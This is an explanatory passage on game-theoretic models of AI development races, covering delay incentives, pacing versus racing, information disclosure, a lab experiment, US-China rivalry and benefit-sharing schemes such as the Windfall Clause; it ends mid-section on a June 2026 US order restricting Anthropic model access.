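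Delay gives safety research more time. In Gan's main scenario, another year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. But a slower developer also spends more months running systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month." Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of danger over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

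Each developer tries to maximize

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance of no catastrophe. H is the average of the hazards that the developers' chosen speeds would produce. The second factor reduces the payoff by r for each of the T months before the developer finishes, because later money is worth less. In the last factor, B is what the developer is worth even if it does not win, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the chance of winning it.

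Gan sets r at 0.25% a month and the prize at half the industry's total value. The chance of winning depends only partly on who finishes first, because customers can switch to a later model. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three tie.

On these figures, another month of delay reduces a developer's payoff by 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win, for a total of 2.75%. The delay affects only the developer's own third of the industry's hazard, so the month's safety benefit must be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before waiting is worthwhile.

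If a common rule delays all three developers at once, their chances of winning stay the same and the delay reduces the whole industry's hazard. The only remaining loss is 0.25%. Gan divides the much higher hurdle for a racing developer into three parts.

| Part of the hurdle | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Discounting, because the money comes later | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality, because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.50 |
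| Contest, because a rival may win the prize | 7.50 |
| Total, before rounding | 8.25 |

If a month of delay would remove 5% of cumulative hazard, for example, the three developers would accept the delay together, but none would accept it alone. Gan then calculates how fast they would go under different conditions.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
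|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same developers, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule that brings the risk down to 6% almost stops capability research and takes more than four years longer than racing. A government worried about foreign competition might not accept that. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best rule still leaves nearly an even chance of catastrophe. If one developer slows to 0.06% on its own, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls no further than 57%.

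### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Gan's figures depend heavily on assumptions. The 75% is an input that Gan took, along with the 18 months and the three companies, from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strongly the market would have to reward speed to make them do so, without observing the actual reward.

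The share of the added risk attributed to the contest also depends on which change is counted first. Racing carries a 75% risk and the common rule about 6%, a gap of 69 points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which accounts for 91% of the gap. But if each developer first had to count all the danger that its own research adds, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest would then lower it from 33% to about 6%, which is only 39% of the gap.

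Both figures are correct because the two causes multiply each other's effects. Because of the contest, a developer loses 2.5% of its payoff by delaying a month, and the hazard externality raises this figure to 7.5% because the developer counts only a third of the danger. Removing either cause makes the other much less harmful. The average over the two orders is 65%.

If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% or 20% of the gap, and 44% on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger problem. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of only 5% to 10% for very bad outcomes. Below a risk of about 12%, no contest of any strength is consistent with the assumed speed, because developers would go even faster without one. Gan's ranking of the policies is therefore more reliable than the percentages.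 At both risk levels that Gan examines in detail, the common rule does better than removing the contest, which does better than racing.

### How much of a safety gain survives a race

Gan's model shows risk compensation across the industry. If every developer has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing developers raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would fall to 4.1% if developers also followed a common rule on speed. The White House Accord, the voluntary agreement on safety controls that six companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed.

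The modeled increase in speed is probably too large. Spending 25% on safety and 75% on capability research leaves nothing for customers, and no company could give up all its sales for long. The developers in Gan's model can do this because the model leaves out income earned during the takeoff period.

Gan also looked at what happens when safety research becomes more productive, so that the same effort yields more knowledge. This is closer to what sharing would do, because a developer that can read its rivals' findings learns more each month than one that has to discover everything itself. Gan did not model the sharing of safety research, though, so applying these results to it is an inference.

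| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers kept their old speed | Capability research when they race | Risk when they race | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

Developers speed up because, with better safety research, another month of delay removes less danger and so is less worthwhile. If the inference is sound, shared safety research makes the race both safer and faster. Between two thirds and three quarters of the safety gain remains after developers speed up. In the last row, developers are doing as much capability research as they can, so they cannot use up as much of the gain. This fits Modeling Cooperation's point that safety improvements are most reliable when companies are already at their limit.

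These results are more encouraging than the example in which Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could backfire. One reason is that developers in Gan's model speed up gradually, while states in the earlier model can jump to a much more dangerous version. Another is that Gan's developers are already racing hard at the start, so they have less restraint to lose. If developers begin to hold back their most dangerous systems, the earlier model may become the better guide.

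Shared research could also have worse results than the table suggests if it included techniques that improved capability. But working together might reduce hostility, which Gan's model does not include. Either way, safety research is unlikely to end the race by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two companies may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as AI capability can possibly advance.

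### Publishing every capability finding

Developers usually worry that shared safety work will reveal how to build more capable systems. Gan finds that if every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none would have a reason to race, and they would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

Sharing every finding with all the developers at once would remove both causes of the excessive speed. The contest would disappear because no developer could get ahead. The hazard externality would also disappear, since they would all be advancing the same technology. If one of three developers did more research, it would bring everyone's finishing date forward by a third as much as if all three had done so, and add a third as much danger. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the developer would weigh them as the whole industry would, and would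 accept another month of delay whenever the value of a month was above 0.25%.

Gan gives three reasons real publication falls short of this. A delay before publication gives the developer a head start, which brings back part of the contest. Developers may keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. The findings also reach foreign rivals, whose response the model leaves out.

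Private research may be the hardest of the three to prevent. Each developer would gain most if it kept its own findings and read everyone else's, so the arrangement would need some way to detect developers that withhold findings. Releasing a finished model for anyone to download, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, is far from enough, because the model does not show how its developer trained it or what the developer is working on next.

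Gan's model is also mainly about the danger that developers lose control of their own AI. It leaves out the possibility that publishing everything could help criminals or hostile governments cause harm with AI, so it is a poor argument for publishing dangerous techniques. But it does show that the effects of capability spillover depend on who receives it. A developer that reveals a technique to one rival may lose its lead, while a rule that made every developer reveal everything would leave no one with a lead.

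### The number of developers

If competition makes developers less careful, more competitors could increase the risk. In Gan's main scenario, two developers each put 11% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With three developers, the figures are 50% and 75%. With four or five, each developer puts in the maximum of 95%, and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that an additional developer adds danger only by changing how fast developers go. If each developer instead brings its own danger, Gan finds that each may do less capability research as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in the cases calculated.

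Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence. Dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts spending toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely.

They also identify a critical number of companies above which companies keep racing even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another company caused, so it may as well try to win.

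An invented example shows how this can happen. Four companies compete for a prize worth 10, and each would lose 20 in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if all four race and 35% if one drops out. A company that races has a one in four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so it expects to gain 1.5 from the prize (0.25 × 60% × 10) and lose 8 from a catastrophe (40% × 20), a net loss of 6.5. If it drops out, it expects to lose 7 (35% × 20), so it races. Yet even a company that was certain to win the four-way race would expect to lose 2.

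Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can make companies safer when there are fewer of them, because they have room to invest in both safety and capability. Computing credits that help developers do safety research when there are few of them could therefore be dangerous in a crowded race.

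Sharing a safety technique may add competitors to the race if the technique also helps new companies reach the frontier. In Gan's ideal case, where developers publish everything immediately, the extra competitors would not make developers go faster, because nobody could gain a lead. If developers published only some of their findings, newcomers could use those to catch up and then keep their own discoveries secret.

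## When will rivals slow down together out of self-interest?

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. Companies might also slow down without an enforceable agreement if each expected to lose more from a disaster than it would gain by going faster.

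In 2019, Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make a developer more likely to cooperate: it trusts the others to cooperate, gains a lot from mutual cooperation, loses little by cooperating alone, gains little by exploiting a cooperative rival, and suffers when nobody cooperates. In a stag hunt, trust is the probability p that the others cooperate, and the other four conditions describe the payoffs. In newer models, developers can also watch each other and change course, which affects how much each condition matters.

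### Racing or pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as they can go). They can change speed at any time, and a firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a risk that stays the same or grows as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

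At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate b. Since a is larger than b, both firms earn more when both advance.

Suppose the firms start level and exactly on the threshold. If they pace, they both advance at speed g, stay on the threshold and face no danger. Their profits grow at g(a − b). If a firm discounts the future at rate r, a stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows steadily is worth 1 divided by the difference between r and the growth rate. Pacing is therefore worth

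1 / [r − g(a − b)].

If they race, their profits grow faster, at a − b, but they face a hazard h. The hazard works like extra discounting, because later profits arrive only if there has been no disaster. Racing is worth

1 / [r + h − (a − b)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when r − g(a − b) is no larger than r + h − (a − b), which simplifies to

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the profit growth it gives up. If a − b is 0.1 and g is 0.5, the right side is 0.05, so with time measured in years, the firms prefer pacing once racing carries about a 5% chance of disaster per year. If the hazard grows during the race, h is the "effective hazard," the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

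An outcome can be better for both firms without being an equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Pacing can be an equilibrium in this model because each firm sees the other's progress immediately and can threaten to race forever if the other breaks away. A firm that breaks away therefore gets only the payoff from racing.

But racing can also be an equilibrium. If the firms are level and one always races, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the faster firm determines how far capability exceeds safety. A leading firm can reduce the danger for a while, but only by letting its rival catch up. Slowing to speed g costs it (1 − g)a in profit growth, so it prefers to race unless the hazard is higher than that. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, the model has three regions.

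| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, as in a stag hunt, both firms would rather pace, but each races if it expects the other to race. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 per unit of its current profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by waiting for the rival to catch up first. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

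The model supports Askell and colleagues' point that firms cooperate more readily when a race would hurt them. But it includes only the firms' own lost profits, so when the hazard is below 0.05, two firms would race even if a disaster would harm everyone else far more than it harmed them.

The condition is also harder to meet in a fast-growing market. If a − b were 1 instead of 0.1, the profits of racing firms would grow by a factor of about 2.7 each year. Pacing would then be in their interest only if the hazard exceeded 0.5, or roughly a 39% chance of disaster each year. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026. Not all of that growth came from better models, but a company growing that fast gives up a lot by slowing down.

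Whether a leader slows down also depends on where it starts. If capability is already far above the threshold, safety takes a long time to catch up, and the firms remain in danger while they wait. The leader may then prefer to race forever, even if the same hazard would have led it to slow down from a safer start.

Two cooperating firms may also each earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. They can do so if the hazard is constant above the threshold and r + h is less than a, as in the example when r is 0.15 and h is 0.08. Companies could therefore cooperate for their own benefit and still put everyone at risk.

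### When safety research gets faster

Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the hazard at which pacing becomes an equilibrium falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the hazard at which racing stops being an equilibrium falls from 0.15 to 0.06. Pacing firms now advance at 80% of full speed, so they would gain less growth by racing.

Whether faster safety progress can rule out racing depends on how the danger increases. If the hazard jumps to 0.12 as soon as a firm crosses the threshold and stays there, racing is no longer an equilibrium once g is above 0.6. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1. When g is near 1, racing firms exceed the threshold only slightly, so the danger and the extra profit from racing shrink together.

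In Gan's model of three developers, better safety research makes developers speed up, an example of risk compensation. The same effect exists here because faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous. But faster safety progress also reduces the extra growth from racing, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that this reduction matters at least as much as the lower danger, provided the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate.

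The two models also treat speed differently. Gan's developers face some danger at any speed, and those that race start with half their computing power free for other uses. In the newer model, racing firms are already going as fast as they can, while pacing firms can follow a faster threshold without danger. If such a clear threshold exists, sharing safety research looks more attractive because it would raise g for everyone. Real developers have no such clear line, and two companies that disagree about where it is may each believe that only the other is racing.

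### Stopping for good

A company that pauses can start again, so it can threaten to resume the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh look at what happens when stopping is permanent and the danger comes from building more advanced technology rather than from using it. In that case, the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning money from what they have built.

Suppose again that a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, and that the hazard doubles each year. If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.1, because joint progress raises each firm's profit at a rate of only a − b. But a firm acting alone compares the hazard with a, the full benefit of its own progress, and continues until the hazard reaches 0.3.

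At that point, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. Self-interest therefore leads both to stop without an agreement, but about 1.6 years later than they would have chosen together. This delay adds about a 25% chance of disaster.

The result is worse if a firm learns only later that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses business to the other and remains exposed to the danger the other creates by continuing to advance. This is what Askell and colleagues meant by the cost of cooperating alone, and it grows with the length of the delay.

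In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a is 0.5, b is 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1 in each period. If news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average to reach the other, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. With faster news, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, so the technology can still advance past the point where they would have stopped if they could see each other perfectly.

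Firms may also suspect that a rival would never stop, even when stopping was in its interest. In the same example, suppose news takes two periods to arrive on average. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, each would gain by stopping first, and two rational firms become less likely to race forever as that chance rises. These percentages are low because racing in this example is extremely dangerous, with a 63% chance of disaster in each period.

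Trust helps, as Askell and colleagues expected, but no amount of it makes stopping first worthwhile if rivals take too long to find out that a firm has stopped. Finding out faster does not always help. Two firms might plan to stop on the same date, but if each can soon check whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof, and the plan fails.

When there is about an 8% chance that a rival is rational, a joint stop is possible if news of one company's actions takes more than 2.3 periods on average to reach the other company. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If news travels even faster, a company does better by stopping first, because its rival will follow almost immediately. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do more harm than good if the companies trust each other very little and had planned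 to stop together.

### Should rivals know how strong the others are?

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far they have advanced. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* accounts for this by letting each firm hide its progress for a fixed time. A firm that breaks away can then race while its rival is still going slowly. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, it cannot catch up.

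The table uses the model's formula with the earlier values (a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and g = 0.5), a discount rate of 0.15, and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest hidden lead time at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.06 | 1.0 years |
| 0.08 | 3.1 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any length |

If progress stays hidden for longer than this, both firms would be better off pacing but neither will, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The limits are this long only because the example assumes slow change. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the limit of 1.0 years would shrink to about five weeks. Firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside each company.

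Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, are more cautious about revealing capability, because it can calm a race between states that are far apart but make a close race more dangerous. The balance depends on how decisive a small lead is. In an earlier draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give the probability that competitor i beats competitor j as

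e^(m × kᵢ) / [e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ)],

where k is a competitor's performance and m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, a 77% chance when m is 6 and a 98% chance when m is 20. In their main example, with high enmity, revealing everyone's capability increases the danger when m is above about 6 and reduces it when m is lower. Armstrong and colleagues had found the information more dangerous because they assumed that even the tiniest lead guaranteed victory.

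The draft also covers the case in which the loser's AI can cause a disaster. Each competitor then partly free-rides on the other's precautions. If enmity is 0.9 and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, competitors that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, take 45% fewer precautions than they would if only the winner's mattered.

The two sets of results differ mainly because of what competitors can do with the information. In Emery-Xu et al.'s model, competitors choose their level of safety once, so knowing a rival's strength can help them beat it but not respond to its next move. When firms can respond, the same information lets them punish a firm that stops cooperating.

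A small lead in the commercial AI market doesn't seem decisive, which favors openness. A government that expects AI to bring a sudden military advantage would see the race as much more decisive, and might be right to fear that a close comparison with its rival would lead both to cut corners. Rivals could reduce this danger by letting a neutral party check that each keeps to an agreed pace, without publishing their exact scores. The neutral party would have to report violations quickly.

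### A race between people

These models assume that companies calculate well, or at least know when a rival might not. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs. Each ran a company and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round, moving forward one step for Safe and one and a half for Unsafe.

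| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Payoff from Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, while tied companies got 50 each. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe.

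Over nine rounds, the expected length of the race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. But a single Unsafe choice against a player who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, and would be worth about 99 units on average even in the 90% group. In the higher-risk games, both players would therefore benefit greatly from mutual restraint, but each had a strong incentive to break it.

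Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. They had also predicted that players' general willingness to take risks would matter, but found no evidence that it did. The difference between the 10% group and the others is hard to interpret because they added that group later and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

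The headline results came from looking for other patterns after these predictions had failed. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In a fuller analysis, this ratio was about 1.8 for players who had just chosen Safe. In another analysis, of the kind planned before the experiment, the same ratio was only 1.3 and could have been due to chance.

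The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, which was barely statistically significant. With players' first choices excluded, the reduction was 21% and no longer significant. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being further ahead was linked to somewhat higher odds of choosing Unsafe again.

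A laboratory game with known rules and payoffs can show whether people copy a rival's behavior, which is hard to observe in real companies. This one gives some evidence that unsafe behavior spreads between competitors, even when the personal risk is high. But it cannot test whether a shared disaster would make rivals slow down, because each player's setback hurt only that player. Companies also have boards and lawyers, and more at stake than the players' £2.

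### The United States and China

Governments, unlike the firms in these models, can attack a rival's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a paper for RAND, models the United States and China as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth. But when they play only once, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other chooses, and both end up with less growth than if they had cooperated. Sabotage could be tempting even if it slowed the saboteur's own growth, because concern for relative position can turn a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other does, into a prisoner's dilemma.

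Root then adds three features to the game: powerful new weapons that come with a breakthrough, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each makes the rivalry more unstable. Repeated play usually makes cooperation easier, but not if a country may gain a weapon that leaves its rivals unable to punish it.

In Root's analysis, cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. This matches the finding that firms slow down only when the hazard is high enough. An earlier RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reaches a similar result by comparing the benefit of being first with the risks of accelerating. If the risks seem larger, two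 countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the two countries are already in a "trust dilemma," which resembles a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Those who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumption implies racing is extremely dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose everything may start a war, and a developer in a hurry may lose control of its own system. If states care most about survival, both should prefer to cooperate as long as each can trust the other to keep cooperating.

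The disagreement is largely about what a country expects to happen if it wins the race. A country that expects to control the technology and avoid a war has a reason to race even when its rival holds back. If it expects to lose control of the technology or end up in a war, trust and monitoring could be enough to make it cooperate.

Two governments may also estimate the hazard differently. In the example with limits of 0.05 and 0.15, suppose one government puts it at 0.08 and the other at 0.02. The first would pace if its rival did, but the second prefers to race, so better monitoring alone would not get both to pace. Shared evidence about the danger might, if it persuaded the second government that the hazard was above 0.05.

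## Can money or access win over parties that would otherwise stay out?

A government that doubts the danger may keep racing even after its rivals have shown it their evidence. They can then offer it a side payment, which is money, access or another benefit that persuades a party to join an agreement. The parties that gain most from the agreement provide this benefit to those that would otherwise lose or gain too little to join.

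Suppose state B could race for a prize worth 100. It has a 20% chance of winning and the race costs it 10, so racing is worth 10 on average to B. B's program also endangers the leader, A, which would gain 25 if B stopped. Both gain if A pays B between 10 and 25 to stop. The Nash bargaining solution would set the payment at 17.5.

A payment works only if each party does better inside the agreement than outside it and believes that the payment will arrive. If B would lose 10 by stopping, has to stop first, and thinks A is only 50% likely to pay, it needs an offer of more than 20. If B puts the chance below 40%, even 25, the most A would offer, is too little, and the deal fails although both would gain from it.

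In a safety agreement, passing the first test also means offering more than a state could gain by free-riding.

### What the parties could offer

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three forms that such benefits could take.

| Form | Examples | Main attraction | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for development | Computing power, data, training for engineers, information about training methods | Recipients can build AI for their own languages and needs | More people can build dangerous systems, and more developers may join the race |
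| Access to models | Subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries, models that anyone can download | Recipients avoid the cost of building a model | Misuse, and dependence on the supplier |
| Profits | Cash, company shares, a global fund | Recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most | Companies and taxpayers may refuse to pay, and it is unclear who should receive the money |

Supporters of benefit sharing want different things from it. Some want faster growth in poorer countries, which money or cheap access could bring. Others want those countries to have a say in how AI develops, which requires the countries to have their own resources. Governments of leading AI states may want allies, customers or wider support for safety standards. A free subscription could therefore please a country's businesses but disappoint a government that had hoped for a domestic AI industry.

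A benefit can also be worth much less to the recipient than it costs the giver. Computing power is little use without engineers, and Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Cash avoids part of this problem because recipients can spend it on engineers, cables, or something unrelated to AI.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published at Oxford, defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety." The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The last two can conflict, since the skills that help a country build useful AI may also help it build dangerous AI.

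### Benefits as a price for joining

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could trade benefits for cooperation, offering money or monitored access to its best models to states that join a coalition on safe AI development. The United States could also use such offers to protect its lead and gain time for more safety work. If sharing is a matter of fairness, however, a poor country should receive benefits whether or not it signs a safety agreement.

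Dennis and colleagues add that sharing could make losing a race less damaging. If a lagging state expects to receive part of the winner's wealth and technology, it has less reason to take risks to win. B is in this position in the opening example.

Benefits can persuade a state to sign an agreement only if it wouldn't get them without signing. AI already spreads through ordinary trade, and some Chinese models that anyone can download are only months behind the leading American ones. If access to the best American model is worth 10 to a country and a free Chinese model is worth 7, the country gains only 3 by signing to get the American one.

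What it takes to win over a party also depends on what that party has to give up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. Cash might be enough for a state with no frontier developer, but a state that gave up a leading AI program might demand power, such as a copy of the most advanced model or a veto over its use. Sharing power would ease the recipient's concern about relative gains, but it would make the giver more worried about its own position.

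### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could also commit to giving away a large part of any extreme profits, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 with the Windfall Clause. The clause might apply only once a company's profits reached a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Companies would sign early, while such profits still seemed unlikely and the promise cost them little.

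*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which e is the enmity between competitors. The winner gives away a share t of its prize, and d measures how much companies dislike giving the money to the chosen causes. At d = 0 they value a donation as much as their own profit, and at d = 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

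If the winner's AI works, the payoffs are

winner: 1 − td

loser: (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d).

The winner is ahead by (1 − t)e, so winning matters less as the pledge grows. If companies pledge everything, the winner and loser do equally well and nobody has a reason to cut safety. This holds even if the loser receives none of the money and doesn't prefer the donation to a rival's profit, because the pledge still shrinks the winner's advantage.

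A company also compares the gain from winning with what it would lose in a disaster. The clause therefore has the same effect on safety as reducing enmity from e to

e × (1 − t) / (1 − td).

Suppose two companies know each other's capability, the enmity e is 0.5, d is 0.2 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, or 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The table shows the effects of different pledges.

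| Share pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's average payoff | Rival's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader more than doubles its average payoff by pledging almost two thirds of its prize, because the pledge removes a 60% chance of ending up with nothing. In this model, if any pledge makes the leader better off, its best pledge is always the smallest one that removes the danger.

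The companies could also sign before they know who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, which has two companies, both gain by pledging everything as long as d is below about 0.4. With five companies the race is more dangerous, and their formula puts the limit at about 0.67. Companies would therefore sign even if they would rather see a rival win than see the money go to the chosen causes.

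The clause fails if companies dislike the donations too much. If d were 0.8 in the table's example, removing the danger would take a pledge of 88%, and the leader's payoff would fall from 0.40 to 0.29. No smaller pledge would make the leader better off either. The clause also doesn't help a leader so far ahead that it already takes full precautions, because it would give up money without becoming any safer.

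These results assume that only one company can win and that a disaster leaves every company with nothing. In reality, several companies might make enormous profits, and a company might expect to survive a rival's accident. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which prevents free-riding but gives each of them a veto. If a Chinese developer or a newcomer refused, the American companies' pledges would not apply.

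Sharing the prize also doesn't address the danger that a company's speed creates for others. Gan's model implies that the safety benefit needed to make a developer wait another month would fall from about 8.3% of cumulative hazard to 4.5% if the three developers shared half of the prize for market leadership equally, and to 0.75% if they shared all of it. Even 0.75% is three times the 0.25% needed under a common rule.

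### Would the winner pay?

The model also assumes that the winner keeps its promise. Bova and colleagues found that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead, because the race would become more dangerous again. But that reason disappears once the race is over. With the 65.2% pledge, the winner could raise its payoff from 0.87 to 1 by keeping the money. If both companies had thought from the start that the winner was only 50% likely to pay, the chance of disaster would have been about 45% instead of zero.

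O'Keefe and colleagues recognized that a company with that much wealth might also be able to disrupt any legal case against it. Promises have come under strain even when much less money was involved. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues report that by early 2025 it was said to be planning to abandon this arrangement to attract investors.

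Governments have a poor record too. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023. Promises about AI can be vaguer. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would limit the computing power behind advanced AI. In return, its article on sharing benefits commits states only to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute them, without specifying what each government would receive or when.

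Paying earlier can make a promise more believable. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund's value would rise with the companies' profits. Recipients would not have to wait for a winner to be generous, but they would still depend on the laws of the country where the companies are based.

A party that is paid early can take the money and then go back to racing. The parties could exchange money and restraint in small steps, so that neither side has much to lose at any one time. This works less well if one step could give a party a decisive advantage, since that party would then have no reason to take the next step.

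### The June 2026 suspension

Access is easier to deliver than a share of future profits, but it is easy to withdraw. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

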